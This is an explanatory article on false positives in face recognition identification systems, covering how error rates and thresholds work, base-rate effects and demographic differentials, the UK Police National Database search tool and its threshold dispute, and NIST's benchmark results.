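# False positives in identification systems and what accuracy figures conceal

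## How a face search works and how its errors are counted

An identification system searches stored records for a match to a trace of an unknown person, such as a fingerprint, a car's number plate or an image of a face. A false positive occurs when the system reports a match between two different people. Police forces, border agencies, casinos and shops use face recognition to identify people, and its sellers often advertise an accuracy of 99 per cent or more.

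Such figures reflect real progress. Engineers have worked on automatic face recognition since the 1960s, but current systems grew out of a change of method around 2014. Researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network on hundreds of photographs of each of about 4,000 people and got much better results than earlier, hand-designed techniques. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies, the country's main scientific academies, the best algorithms of 2023 could search mugshots of 12 million people and return the right entry 99.9 per cent of the time.

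That result applies to people who were in the database and whose photographs met a formal standard. It doesn't cover searches for people who were not in the database, which are the main source of false matches.

### From photograph to score

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's security camera of a man she cannot name. Software finds the face in this still, called the probe image, then straightens, crops and shrinks it, often to about 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show single hairs or skin pores. A neural network then turns this image into a template, which is a list of numbers. Training has pushed the network to produce very similar templates for photographs of the same person, whatever the light or expression, and different templates for different people.

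The police already hold templates for the people in their reference database (technical papers call it the gallery), each with a name or record attached. The software compares two templates by treating them as points in a space of many dimensions and measuring the distance or the angle between them. This gives a similarity score, which is higher when the points are closer. Most systems repeat the comparison for every entry in the database and sort the entries by score.

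Each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores. The National Academies mention scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. A score of 0.92 does not mean a 92 per cent chance that the two images show the same person, and no standard fixes what counts as a strong match. A low score can occur because the images show different people, or because they show the same person but one is out of focus.

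Unlocking a phone requires only a one-to-one comparison between the face at the screen and the owner's template. The detective's one-to-many search is harder. The algorithm must give low scores to everybody in the database except the man himself, who is present in a mated search and absent in a non-mated one. Each extra entry is another chance for a lookalike. If comparisons between two different people score above the system's cut-off once in a million times, a search of 10,000 people will produce a false match about once in every 100 searches, assuming that the comparisons are independent.

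### Candidate lists and alerts

How the scores are used depends on how the owner has set up the system. Criminal investigators usually apply no cut-off score. The software returns a candidate list of the 20, 50 or 200 most similar faces in order, and a person reviews them. Such a search always returns candidates because, as Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, any probe will have some database image as its best match. If the man in the still has never been in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else whom the algorithm rates as most similar to him.

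The National Academies accordingly put the false positive rate of the software in this mode at 100 per cent. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list is only a starting point and the damaging error comes when a reviewer picks a wrong face from it. Investigators work this way to avoid losing leads. In one test on a heavily blurred photograph, two algorithms ranked the right person 16th and 42nd out of 12 million. A strict cut-off would have discarded that lead, but without one somebody has to rule out everyone ranked higher.

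A live face recognition system in a shopping street compares every passing face with a watchlist of people being sought. It raises an alert only when the similarity score passes a threshold, because nobody can review a list of possible matches for each of 30,000 pedestrians. After an alert, an officer looks at the two images and decides whether to approach the person.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more people who are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured this trade-off in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It took video of 401 volunteers who had walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and ran it against a watchlist of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 45, the system recognised the volunteers on 93.8 per cent of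 their passes when they were on the watchlist, and matched them to a stranger on 1.2 per cent of passes when they were not. At 55, the two figures were 89.3 and 0.17 per cent. At 63, there were no false matches, and recognition fell to 83.1 per cent.

The same product therefore has many possible pairs of error rates. Its owner chooses among them by setting the threshold, ideally after weighing the harm of a wrongful stop against the harm of missing a wanted person. The same threshold can also produce different error rates in different settings. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, call thresholds fixed before deployment brittle, because scores shift with image quality and the make-up of the database. The National Academies reported that no algorithm could yet detect that a person is missing from the database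 without also getting worse at finding people who are in it.

### The error rates and what each is a share of

Four rates describe these errors. They differ mainly in their denominators.

The false match rate (FMR) for one-to-one comparison is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that score at or above the threshold. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms, specifies pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. Pairing young men with old women would make the test easier and lower the rate.

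The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold. A search that returns five wrong people counts the same as a search that returns one.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The rest are misses. TPIR excludes searches for people who are not in the database.

The last measure is the false share of alerts, which is the fraction of a system's reported matches that are wrong. An officer would want this number when an alert comes in. A laboratory cannot determine it by testing the software, because it depends on the base rate, the share of people passing the camera who are on the watchlist, and in a laboratory the testers choose that share.

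The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for live facial recognition in England and Wales, uses "false alert rate" as another name for FPIR and defines it as the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walk past the camera. A false alert rate of 0.1 per cent therefore means one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, not one per 1,000 alerts.

A vendor's "accuracy" can be any of these measures or a different one. Often it is TPIR. When Policing Insight, a professional publication, wrote that a system used by UK police returns the correct identity in 99 per cent of cases, it was giving a hit rate. Much academic work has the same limitation. Bhatta and colleagues observe that most of it assumes that everyone in a probe image is also in the database, which removes non-mated searches from the test. An access-control company might instead quote one minus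 the FMR. Such systems are typically set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which would yield "99.99 per cent".

Some accuracy figures are calculated over every face scanned. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in February 2025 that live deployments by Essex Police had produced 61 alerts, all but one of them correct, and gave the overall accuracy as 99.9997 per cent. One error among roughly 330,000 faces would produce that figure, so it appears to be calculated per face. Of the alerts, 98.4 per cent were correct. Both are good results, but the error rate is more than 5,000 times higher per alert than per face. A tally of alerts also leaves out people on the watchlist whom the system failed to flag. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), a force can measure TPIR only by planting known people, such as its own officers, in the crowd and on a test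 watchlist.

Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* counted five cases of mistaken identity in 875 approaches by supermarket staff, or 1 in 175, which is ten times the risk Foodstuffs had calculated from its trial. Facewatch, which supplies British retailers, claims 99.98 per cent accuracy. According to a July 2026 report in Biometric Update, that figure is for two algorithms and a human reviewer working together, so it doesn't show how often the software alone is wrong.

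### A worked example

The College of Policing glossary illustrates its terms with a TPIR of 90 per cent and an FPIR of 0.1 per cent. The college's guidance treats 0.1 per cent as the highest FPIR a force should accept in most deployments. The following example applies those rates to a crowd of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are on the watchlist.

The system recognises 90 of the 100 and misses ten. Of the other 999,900 people, it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, which is about 1,000. An observer can then describe the day in several ways, all of them correct:

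| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 90 of 100 people on the watchlist | 90% |
| FPIR | about 1,000 of 999,900 people not on it | 0.1% |
| Overall accuracy | about 998,990 correct outcomes for 1,000,000 people | 99.9% |
| False share of alerts | about 1,000 of 1,090 alerts | 92% |

The system is 99.9 per cent accurate even though about 92 per cent of its alerts point at the wrong person, because nearly all of its correct results come from not flagging people who were not on the watchlist. A system that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would score higher, at 99.99 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the 100 people on the watchlist.

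Much of this comes from the base rate. If the same crowd contained 10,000 watchlisted people instead of 100, the software would make 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, so only about a tenth of its alerts would be wrong.

Better software also helps, and the example assumes a high error rate by current standards. For Corsight's system at a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory anticipates an FPIR of about 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images. In the original crowd, with 100 watchlisted people, that would give about 175 false alerts to 89 true ones, a false share of two thirds. With a watchlist of 1,800, it anticipates 1 in 57,000, which would give about 18 false alerts and a false share of a sixth. Both rates are extrapolated from only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, in a test with a much larger watchlist, so they could be far off. Still, the Essex result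 of one wrong alert in 61 suggests that a false share far below 92 per cent is attainable on the street.

Shops may be closer to the unfavourable case. In *Facial recognition* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Dix estimates that British adults make about 20 billion shop visits a year and that about 2 million of those involve theft. That is 1 in 10,000, the same base rate as in the example. A system that flagged nobody would therefore be 99.99 per cent accurate, which is higher than the 99.98 per cent Facewatch claims. If a system were instead wrong about 0.02 per cent of thieves and 0.02 per cent of honest customers, it would flag about two innocent visitors for every thief. (Dix puts the ratio at one to one, which seems to be a slip.) The estimate is rough, partly because someone on a shop's watchlist may visit many times without stealing anything, and each such visit raises the base rate.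 Dix suspects that the company's figure comes from test data with similar numbers of offenders and non-offenders. That is a guess, but such a figure could be reported honestly and still be a poor guide to results in shops.

### The same average, divided between two groups

So far, every passer-by has had the same risk of a false positive. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the crowd belong to a group with an FPIR of 0.05 per cent, and 10 per cent to a group with an FPIR of 0.55 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55), so every number in the table stays the same.

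But the larger group, 900,000 people, now accounts for about 450 of the false alerts, while the smaller group, 100,000 people, accounts for about 550, or 55 per cent. A member of the smaller group has a 1 in 182 chance of a false alert, against 1 in 2,000 for everybody else. If the people on the watchlist come from both groups in proportion to their size, alerts are wrong 85 per cent of the time for the larger group and 98 per cent of the time for the smaller one. An officer who has learned from experience how far to trust the system will have learned the average across both groups, and so will trust alerts for the smaller group too much.

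Researchers call a gap like this a demographic differential, and it can arise without anyone intending it, even when the system treats every group the same way. A system usually applies one threshold to everyone because, as NIST explains, it cannot adjust the threshold according to who is in the picture. If the algorithm is worse at telling members of one group apart, more of their comparisons with strangers will score above that threshold. The elevenfold gap in the example is invented, but the National Academies report that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand, depending heavily on the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups for Corsight's system at a threshold of 55, where there were very few false alerts, but it did find one at 50 and below.

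Even a full set of error rates for every group would not measure the harm that errors do to people. A false positive involves two people, and either can suffer for it. On a live camera, the obvious victim is the passer-by whom an officer stops, but the log may also wrongly place the person on the watchlist at the scene. The risk is different in a search like the detective's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the search software in the UK's national police database, notes that a false match affects someone whose photograph was already on file and who may now become a suspect. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image. A reviewer may glance at the photograph on file and move on, or the person in it may be arrested, and the software's error rate is the same in both cases.

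Readers can infer a fact about harm from a single accuracy figure only if that fact must be the same for any two systems with that figure. The two crowds above had the same figure but differed in who received the false alerts, so the figure doesn't show who received them. What other facts about harm can't be inferred from a single accuracy figure?

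## The search tool of the UK Police National Database

Two facts that accuracy figures can conceal are how often a search returns a stranger and who that stranger is likely to be. There are real figures on both for a search tool that police forces across the UK share.

The Police National Database (PND) pools intelligence from every territorial force in the UK and from bodies such as the National Crime Agency. The government created it after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002, and it has included a face search since 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the interior ministry's account of an independent test of the tool, police run about 25,000 face searches a month. Their probe images come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The reference database consists of about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of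 people they have detained. (POST, the UK Parliament's science office, gives a lower count of over 16.5 million facial records.)

The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The Home Office's summary gave one accuracy figure, saying that the tool returns a match in "over 99%" of searches when the right person is in the database. This figure is a TPIR, and the test results support it. The Home Office gave no figure for false positives, writing only that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

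### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. To fill the reference database, it added about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody images of some 116,000 people, with about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The probe images were formal portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies.

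The test included 3,513 mated searches, in which the database contained a reference portrait of the volunteer. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first 3,510 times and second twice, and it could not process the one remaining photograph. Two of the volunteers were identical twins, and the algorithm never mistook one for the other. On this evidence, the tool is close to perfect for every group in the test.

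The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's own portrait in the database, so that any match was a false positive. In those searches a great deal depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
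| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the tool found 99.0 per cent of the people who were in the database it searched, and wrongly returned someone else in 2.7 per cent of searches for people who were not. Hardly any group in the test had a false positive rate near that average. The rate was 0.04 per cent for white people of both sexes, 3.0 per cent for Asian women and 5.3 per cent for Asian men. It was 9.9 per cent for Black women but 0.4 per cent for Black men. A breakdown by ethnicity alone hides this difference, because it gives a single rate of 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

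These rates are based on many photographs of relatively few people. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the laboratory gives their rate a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent. The white rate of 0.04 per cent has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as would be expected if all of that group's false positives came from one volunteer, probably in a single search. The test therefore provides strong evidence of a large gap but cannot measure its size precisely.

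The rate of misses under a strict threshold also differs between ethnic groups. At 0.9 the tool returned no strangers, but it found 97.9 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of Black volunteers. A miss does little direct harm to the person in the probe, but it can matter a lot to the victim of a crime that police then fail to solve.

### The setting behind "over 99%"

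Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, would disclose the threshold that police use. The Home Office did write, however, that the tool's hit rate was over 99 per cent at "the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, TPIR was 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.8. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, as it appears to have done, the police threshold must be about 0.8 or lower.

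At any such setting, the test produced false positives in at least 2.7 per cent of non-mated searches, and in at least 9.9 per cent of those for Black women. A more lenient setting would also have slightly improved the official figure. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises TPIR from 99.0 to 99.8 per cent but increases FPIR twelvefold, and a reader who sees only TPIR would conclude that the tool had improved.

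Whether groups differ only in "limited" circumstances depends on how many police searches are non-mated, which a laboratory test cannot measure. Every search for a thief whom police have never detained is non-mated, because the database has no image of that person.

Operational searches are also harder than those in the laboratory's test. The test's probe images were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most of the volunteers faced the camera. The National Physical Laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit poorer images. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* covers a review in which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate judged a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. The real database is also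 about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so it can contain far more lookalikes. The rates in the table are best read as the algorithm's performance in favourable conditions.

### Whose faces come up

A false match puts people already on file at risk, but the error rates above describe the people in the probe images. A person can be on file only because police once detained and photographed them.

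To find out whose custody images came back, the laboratory recorded the sex and ethnicity of the top-ranked stranger in each non-mated search. It then weighted the searches to imitate different mixes of people whom police might be looking for. One of these mixes followed national arrest numbers:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked false candidates, no threshold | Share of top-ranked false candidates, threshold 0.7 |
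|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Black women make up about 1 per cent of the people arrested in these six groups, but at a threshold of 0.7 they were 9 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates. White men make up 69 per cent of arrests and were 29 per cent of the false candidates. A false candidate usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image. Under this weighting, searches for Black women would produce only about 6 per cent of the false matches, so at least a third of the Black women who came up must have appeared in searches for people from other groups.

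Raising the threshold from nothing to 0.7 reduced false matches for everybody but made them less equal. With no threshold, every non-mated search returned a false candidate, whereas at 0.7 only 13 per cent did. Per 100 such searches, the number with a Black woman as the top-ranked false candidate fell from about four to about one, and the number with a white man fell from 47 to about four. Black women's share of the false candidates more than doubled. A table of percentage shares shows that increase but not the overall reduction, so it can make searching without a threshold look better.

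The laboratory repeated the calculation with equal numbers of probes from each of the six groups, using the same algorithm, reference database and threshold of 0.7. This time Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4 per cent, reversing their order in the table above. The laboratory concluded that the demographic mix of the probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

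Searches with the arrest mix produce fewer errors overall because most people whom police arrest are white men, for whom this algorithm makes few false matches. With an even mix of probes, 34 per cent of non-mated searches returned a stranger, compared with 13 per cent with the arrest mix. But the mix of searches also affects who is falsely matched, so better software cannot by itself equalise the risk. If police search for young Black men more often than for other people, young Black men with custody images will come up as false candidates more often, even if the algorithm is equally good at telling all faces apart.

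The 9 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the real database, however. In the test, each of the six groups supplied a sixth of the reference images, or 30,000. If the PND's custody images have the same demographic mix as arrests, it holds about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test, and about 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many. White men would then have many more potential lookalikes on file, and would probably make up more of the false candidates than the table suggests. The arrest figures are also only a stand-in for the people police search for, whose demographic mix may be different.

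### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

The laboratory had given its findings to the authorities long before the public saw them. Using internal police documents, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the tool was more likely to suggest incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC then ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 per cent to 14 per cent.

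A fall of that size can mean two different things. The first possibility is that police photographs were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold excluded nearly all strangers. Almost all of the 14 per cent would then be true matches. Since even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92 per cent of the true matches in the test, only about 15 per cent of searches would have had a true match to find. In that case, about 40 of the 56 searches in every 100 that used to produce a lead had returned only strangers, and police lost very little when those leads disappeared.

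If many police photographs were instead blurred, dark or taken from above, true matches would get lower scores than they did in the laboratory. A strict threshold would then reject many of them along with the strangers, and forces would really have lost suspects. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. Finding out where would require a record of how many candidates turned out to be the right person, which the percentages of searches with a possible match do not provide.

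The police had a reasonable case for returning to the lower threshold. According to the documents, the higher one had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. In Home Office tests, a 2021 update of the algorithm had increased correct matches sevenfold, so the police knew how useful a good search tool was. They could also argue that the two kinds of error have very different consequences, since a wrong candidate on a list takes up some of a trained operator's time, while a missing one may leave a rapist or a dead body unidentified.

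That argument depends on the human review. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks the match again and looks for other evidence, and the results count as intelligence, never as proof. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so this is real evidence for the police position. But it covers only arrests that somebody recognised as wrongful and reported. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of suspects may have been misidentified. That is plausible if it means that thousands of people appeared on a list by mistake, but there is no evidence that police acted against anything like that number.

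The laboratory did not test the human reviewers and expressly excluded any correction of bias by operators, so its results are not evidence for or against the claim that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. Because the tool makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of the false matches from those groups to give everyone the same protection.

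Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The word "convenience" seems a little unfair to the forces, since at least some of the lost leads presumably pointed to real offenders. He also raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that false matches use up police time as well as harming the people misidentified, so a tool that returns more names does not necessarily make the public safer.

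According to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias the week before. Police chiefs had heard of it over a year earlier. The regulator called the delay disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two spokesmen for the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office had said when it published the test results that the manual checks had always been in place and that police had reissued the training and guidance.

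The NPCC's choice in 2024 between fewer leads and more bias was partly a result of old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's current version is 5.9, and one of its managers said that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but a test of a different product suggests that such an improvement is possible.

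### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers' photographs, with almost the same reference database. The highest score for a stranger was 3,051, and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and falsely matched no one, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

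This impressive result suggests that police can have a useful tool without accepting a biased one. How far it applies to real searches depends on whether a gap remains between the scores of true matches and those of strangers. Poor photographs lower the scores of true matches, and a much larger database raises the score of the most similar stranger. If the two ranges overlap, police will again have to trade false positives against missed matches.

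To give some idea of what that would look like, the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low. At an overall FPIR of 2.0 per cent, Idemia's algorithm had a rate of 3.8 per cent for Black women and 1.9 per cent for white men. Cognitec's, at a similar overall rate of 2.7 per cent, had 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.0 per cent for white men. When the laboratory lowered Idemia's threshold further, to an overall FPIR of 5 per cent, the rates were 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.8 per cent for white men. Even then, differences between age groups were statistically significant but differences between ethnic groups were not. With so few volunteers in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, so this is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. When the laboratory instead set the threshold so high that the algorithm found only 95 per cent of all volunteers, it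 found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black women.

The new algorithm thus seems to make fewer errors and to spread them more evenly. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the algorithm should enter service that year. It is not clear whether it has replaced Cognitec's in PND searches. A 2026 POST briefing names NEC, Cognitec and Idemia as the main suppliers of UK police forces but does not say that any of them has replaced another.

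### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. A year earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate had told forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition technology and not to close any investigation before checking its images against the PND and other relevant databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

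Cara Candelario (2026) summarises the inspectors' 2026 findings for CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. According to this summary, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match, right or wrong. Forces recorded a share of 56 per cent before the threshold changed in 2024. A more lenient threshold could explain the rise, but so could better photographs or a different way of counting.

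According to Candelario, the inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that officers had in some cases placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". This matters because the argument for the lower threshold assumed that the checks would be thorough. The finding doesn't show how often officers relied too much on a match, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. Some forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database were exposed to false matches.

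In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the Home Office promised a statutory framework for these technologies and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The data protection regulator had already called on forces in August to follow its recommendations, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

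An oversight body would need better records than forces now keep. The inspectors found that police did not always log their face searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. This makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence. If officers questioned someone because of a false match and then ruled them out, that person would not appear in a count of arrests and might not appear in the search records either.

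## The US government's benchmark of face recognition algorithms

The Cognitec and Idemia algorithms gave very different results on the same photographs, so a police force needs to know how the algorithm it is buying performs. Few forces could run a test like the National Physical Laboratory's. Buyers and sellers often cite NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation instead, which is free to enter and open to developers from any country. A developer submits its software, and NIST runs it on government photographs that the developer never sees. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page advertising that developer's results, 93 developers had made 341 submissions to the one-to-many test by March 2023.

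### Two rankings by missed matches

The photographs come from US police and immigration records. The largest reference database holds mugshots of 12 million people. NIST (2021) added searches that compare photographs from airport immigration lanes and registered-traveller kiosks with formal portraits. Other searches use profile mugshots, webcam pictures, or border photographs taken at least ten years apart. NIST tests face recognition in video separately.

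One of NIST's two rankings of the algorithms uses no threshold. NIST runs mated searches, in which the person is in the database, and counts how often the right person is not the top result. This ranking suits a detective who will review a list of candidates anyway. It excludes non-mated searches, so it doesn't measure false positives.

The other ranking is meant for automatic systems such as aircraft boarding gates, where staff should rarely have to step in. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold at which 0.3 per cent of non-mated searches return someone, then counts the mated searches in which the right person scores below it. An algorithm that gives strangers high scores needs a higher threshold and so misses more people. The ranking therefore penalises false positives indirectly, but it compares only misses, because NIST sets the same overall FPIR for every algorithm. The 0.3 per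 cent is also an average over everybody searched, so it can hide a gap between groups, as the average did in the two-group example.

Two further tables break down false positives and misses by sex and region of birth. These results don't affect either ranking, so a company can come first even if its algorithm has higher error rates for some groups than for others.

### What a first place means

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in most of the test's scenarios, including every type of mugshot search and the search of visa portraits with border photographs. In the visa search it made over 40 per cent fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry, but the announcement gives no error rates. The best algorithms already missed very few people. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put the miss rate of one of NEC's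 algorithms at 0.15 per cent. At that rate, cutting misses by 40 per cent would change the result of about 6 mated searches in 10,000.

IDEMIA also claims to be in the "top tier in fairness" for FPIR. This claim is about differences between groups, while its first places are for finding people who are in the database.

Other companies make narrower claims. ROC, a Denver company, has advertised itself as the "#1 Western vendor" for investigative search. The claim is based on the ranking without a threshold, on a database of 1.6 million visa applicants, and it excludes non-Western competitors, some of which are among the strongest. Press reports can make results even harder to interpret. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* stated that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88 per cent of 12 million faces, but 12 million is the size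 of the database, and the percentage is a TPIR.

These scores do reflect a large advance. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at NIST, demonstrated it on himself in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten algorithms, using other photographs of himself. The algorithms could rank him first, with a high score, even from a photograph in full profile. With algorithms from about 2023, the search worked only up to a head turn of 60 degrees. The software still fails on a few photographs. For one of these, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th.

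Grother said that a face recognition search will succeed 100 per cent of the time if it uses a recent, leading algorithm, the reference photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and reasonably good. The person must also be in the database, which a detective usually cannot know in advance.

### Gender Shades and the 2019 report

Much of the public concern about group differences began with *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), a study of a different technology. It tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

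A program of this kind sorts each face into one of two built-in categories. It does not compare two faces, so it cannot produce a false match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely cited such results against face recognition, even though the tests behind them did not involve face recognition. Those results were still a good reason to look for similar gaps in face recognition, and NIST did so.

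For the 2019 report, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. With the best photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. NIST took this as a sign that more diverse training data might help, although the study did not investigate causes.

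The widely quoted factor of 10 to 100 comes mainly from one-to-one comparisons. NIST's 2019 evidence on one-to-many search was more limited because it came from a single database of 1.6 million US mugshots. In one analysis, NIST set the threshold to give white men an FPIR of 0.3, 3 or 30 per cent and compared the other groups at the same threshold. NIST found higher false positive rates for Black women in many one-to-many algorithms, but could not detect a difference between groups in a few very accurate ones.

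Search tools that avoid a difference common in one-to-one comparison may do so because they can use the whole database. An algorithm that compares only two faces has just one score, but a search algorithm can check whether a probe image resembles unusually many entries and adjust all the scores accordingly. Some developers do this, but NIST did not establish that this is what removed the differences.

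### The test by sex and region of birth

NIST now publishes one-to-many results for eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe). The reference database holds border photographs of 349,746 people. The 858,098 probe images are high-quality portraits of 654,431 people, taken at immigration application offices. The probe images cover more than a thousand times as many people as the British tests did, so chance affects the results much less.

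For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of non-mated searches for Eastern European women return a stranger, then applies that threshold to everyone. In one example NIST highlights, the FPIR is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, so about 40 per cent of non-mated searches for East Asian women return a stranger. In another, it is 19 times higher for West African women than for European women. NIST also points to results in which no group's rate is more than three times that for Eastern European women.

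NIST's December 2025 slides include detailed results for 38 algorithms from companies such as Idemia, NEC, Clearview AI, Corsight and ROC. The table below shows how often a search for someone in each group returned a stranger from the same group, which is by far the most common kind of false positive in this test. The figures are approximate because NIST rounds them on a logarithmic scale.

| Group | People in the database | Most uneven algorithm | Median of 38 algorithms | One of the two most even algorithms |
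|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 94,115 | 40% | 8% | 0.4% |
| East Asian men | 61,147 | 25% | 1% | 0.2% |
| South Asian women | 63,412 | 25% | 6% | 0.5% |
| South Asian men | 64,094 | 8% | 1% | 0.3% |
| West African women | 10,675 | 13% | 4% | 0.5% |
| West African men | 12,163 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Eastern European women | 27,994 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Eastern European men | 17,188 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

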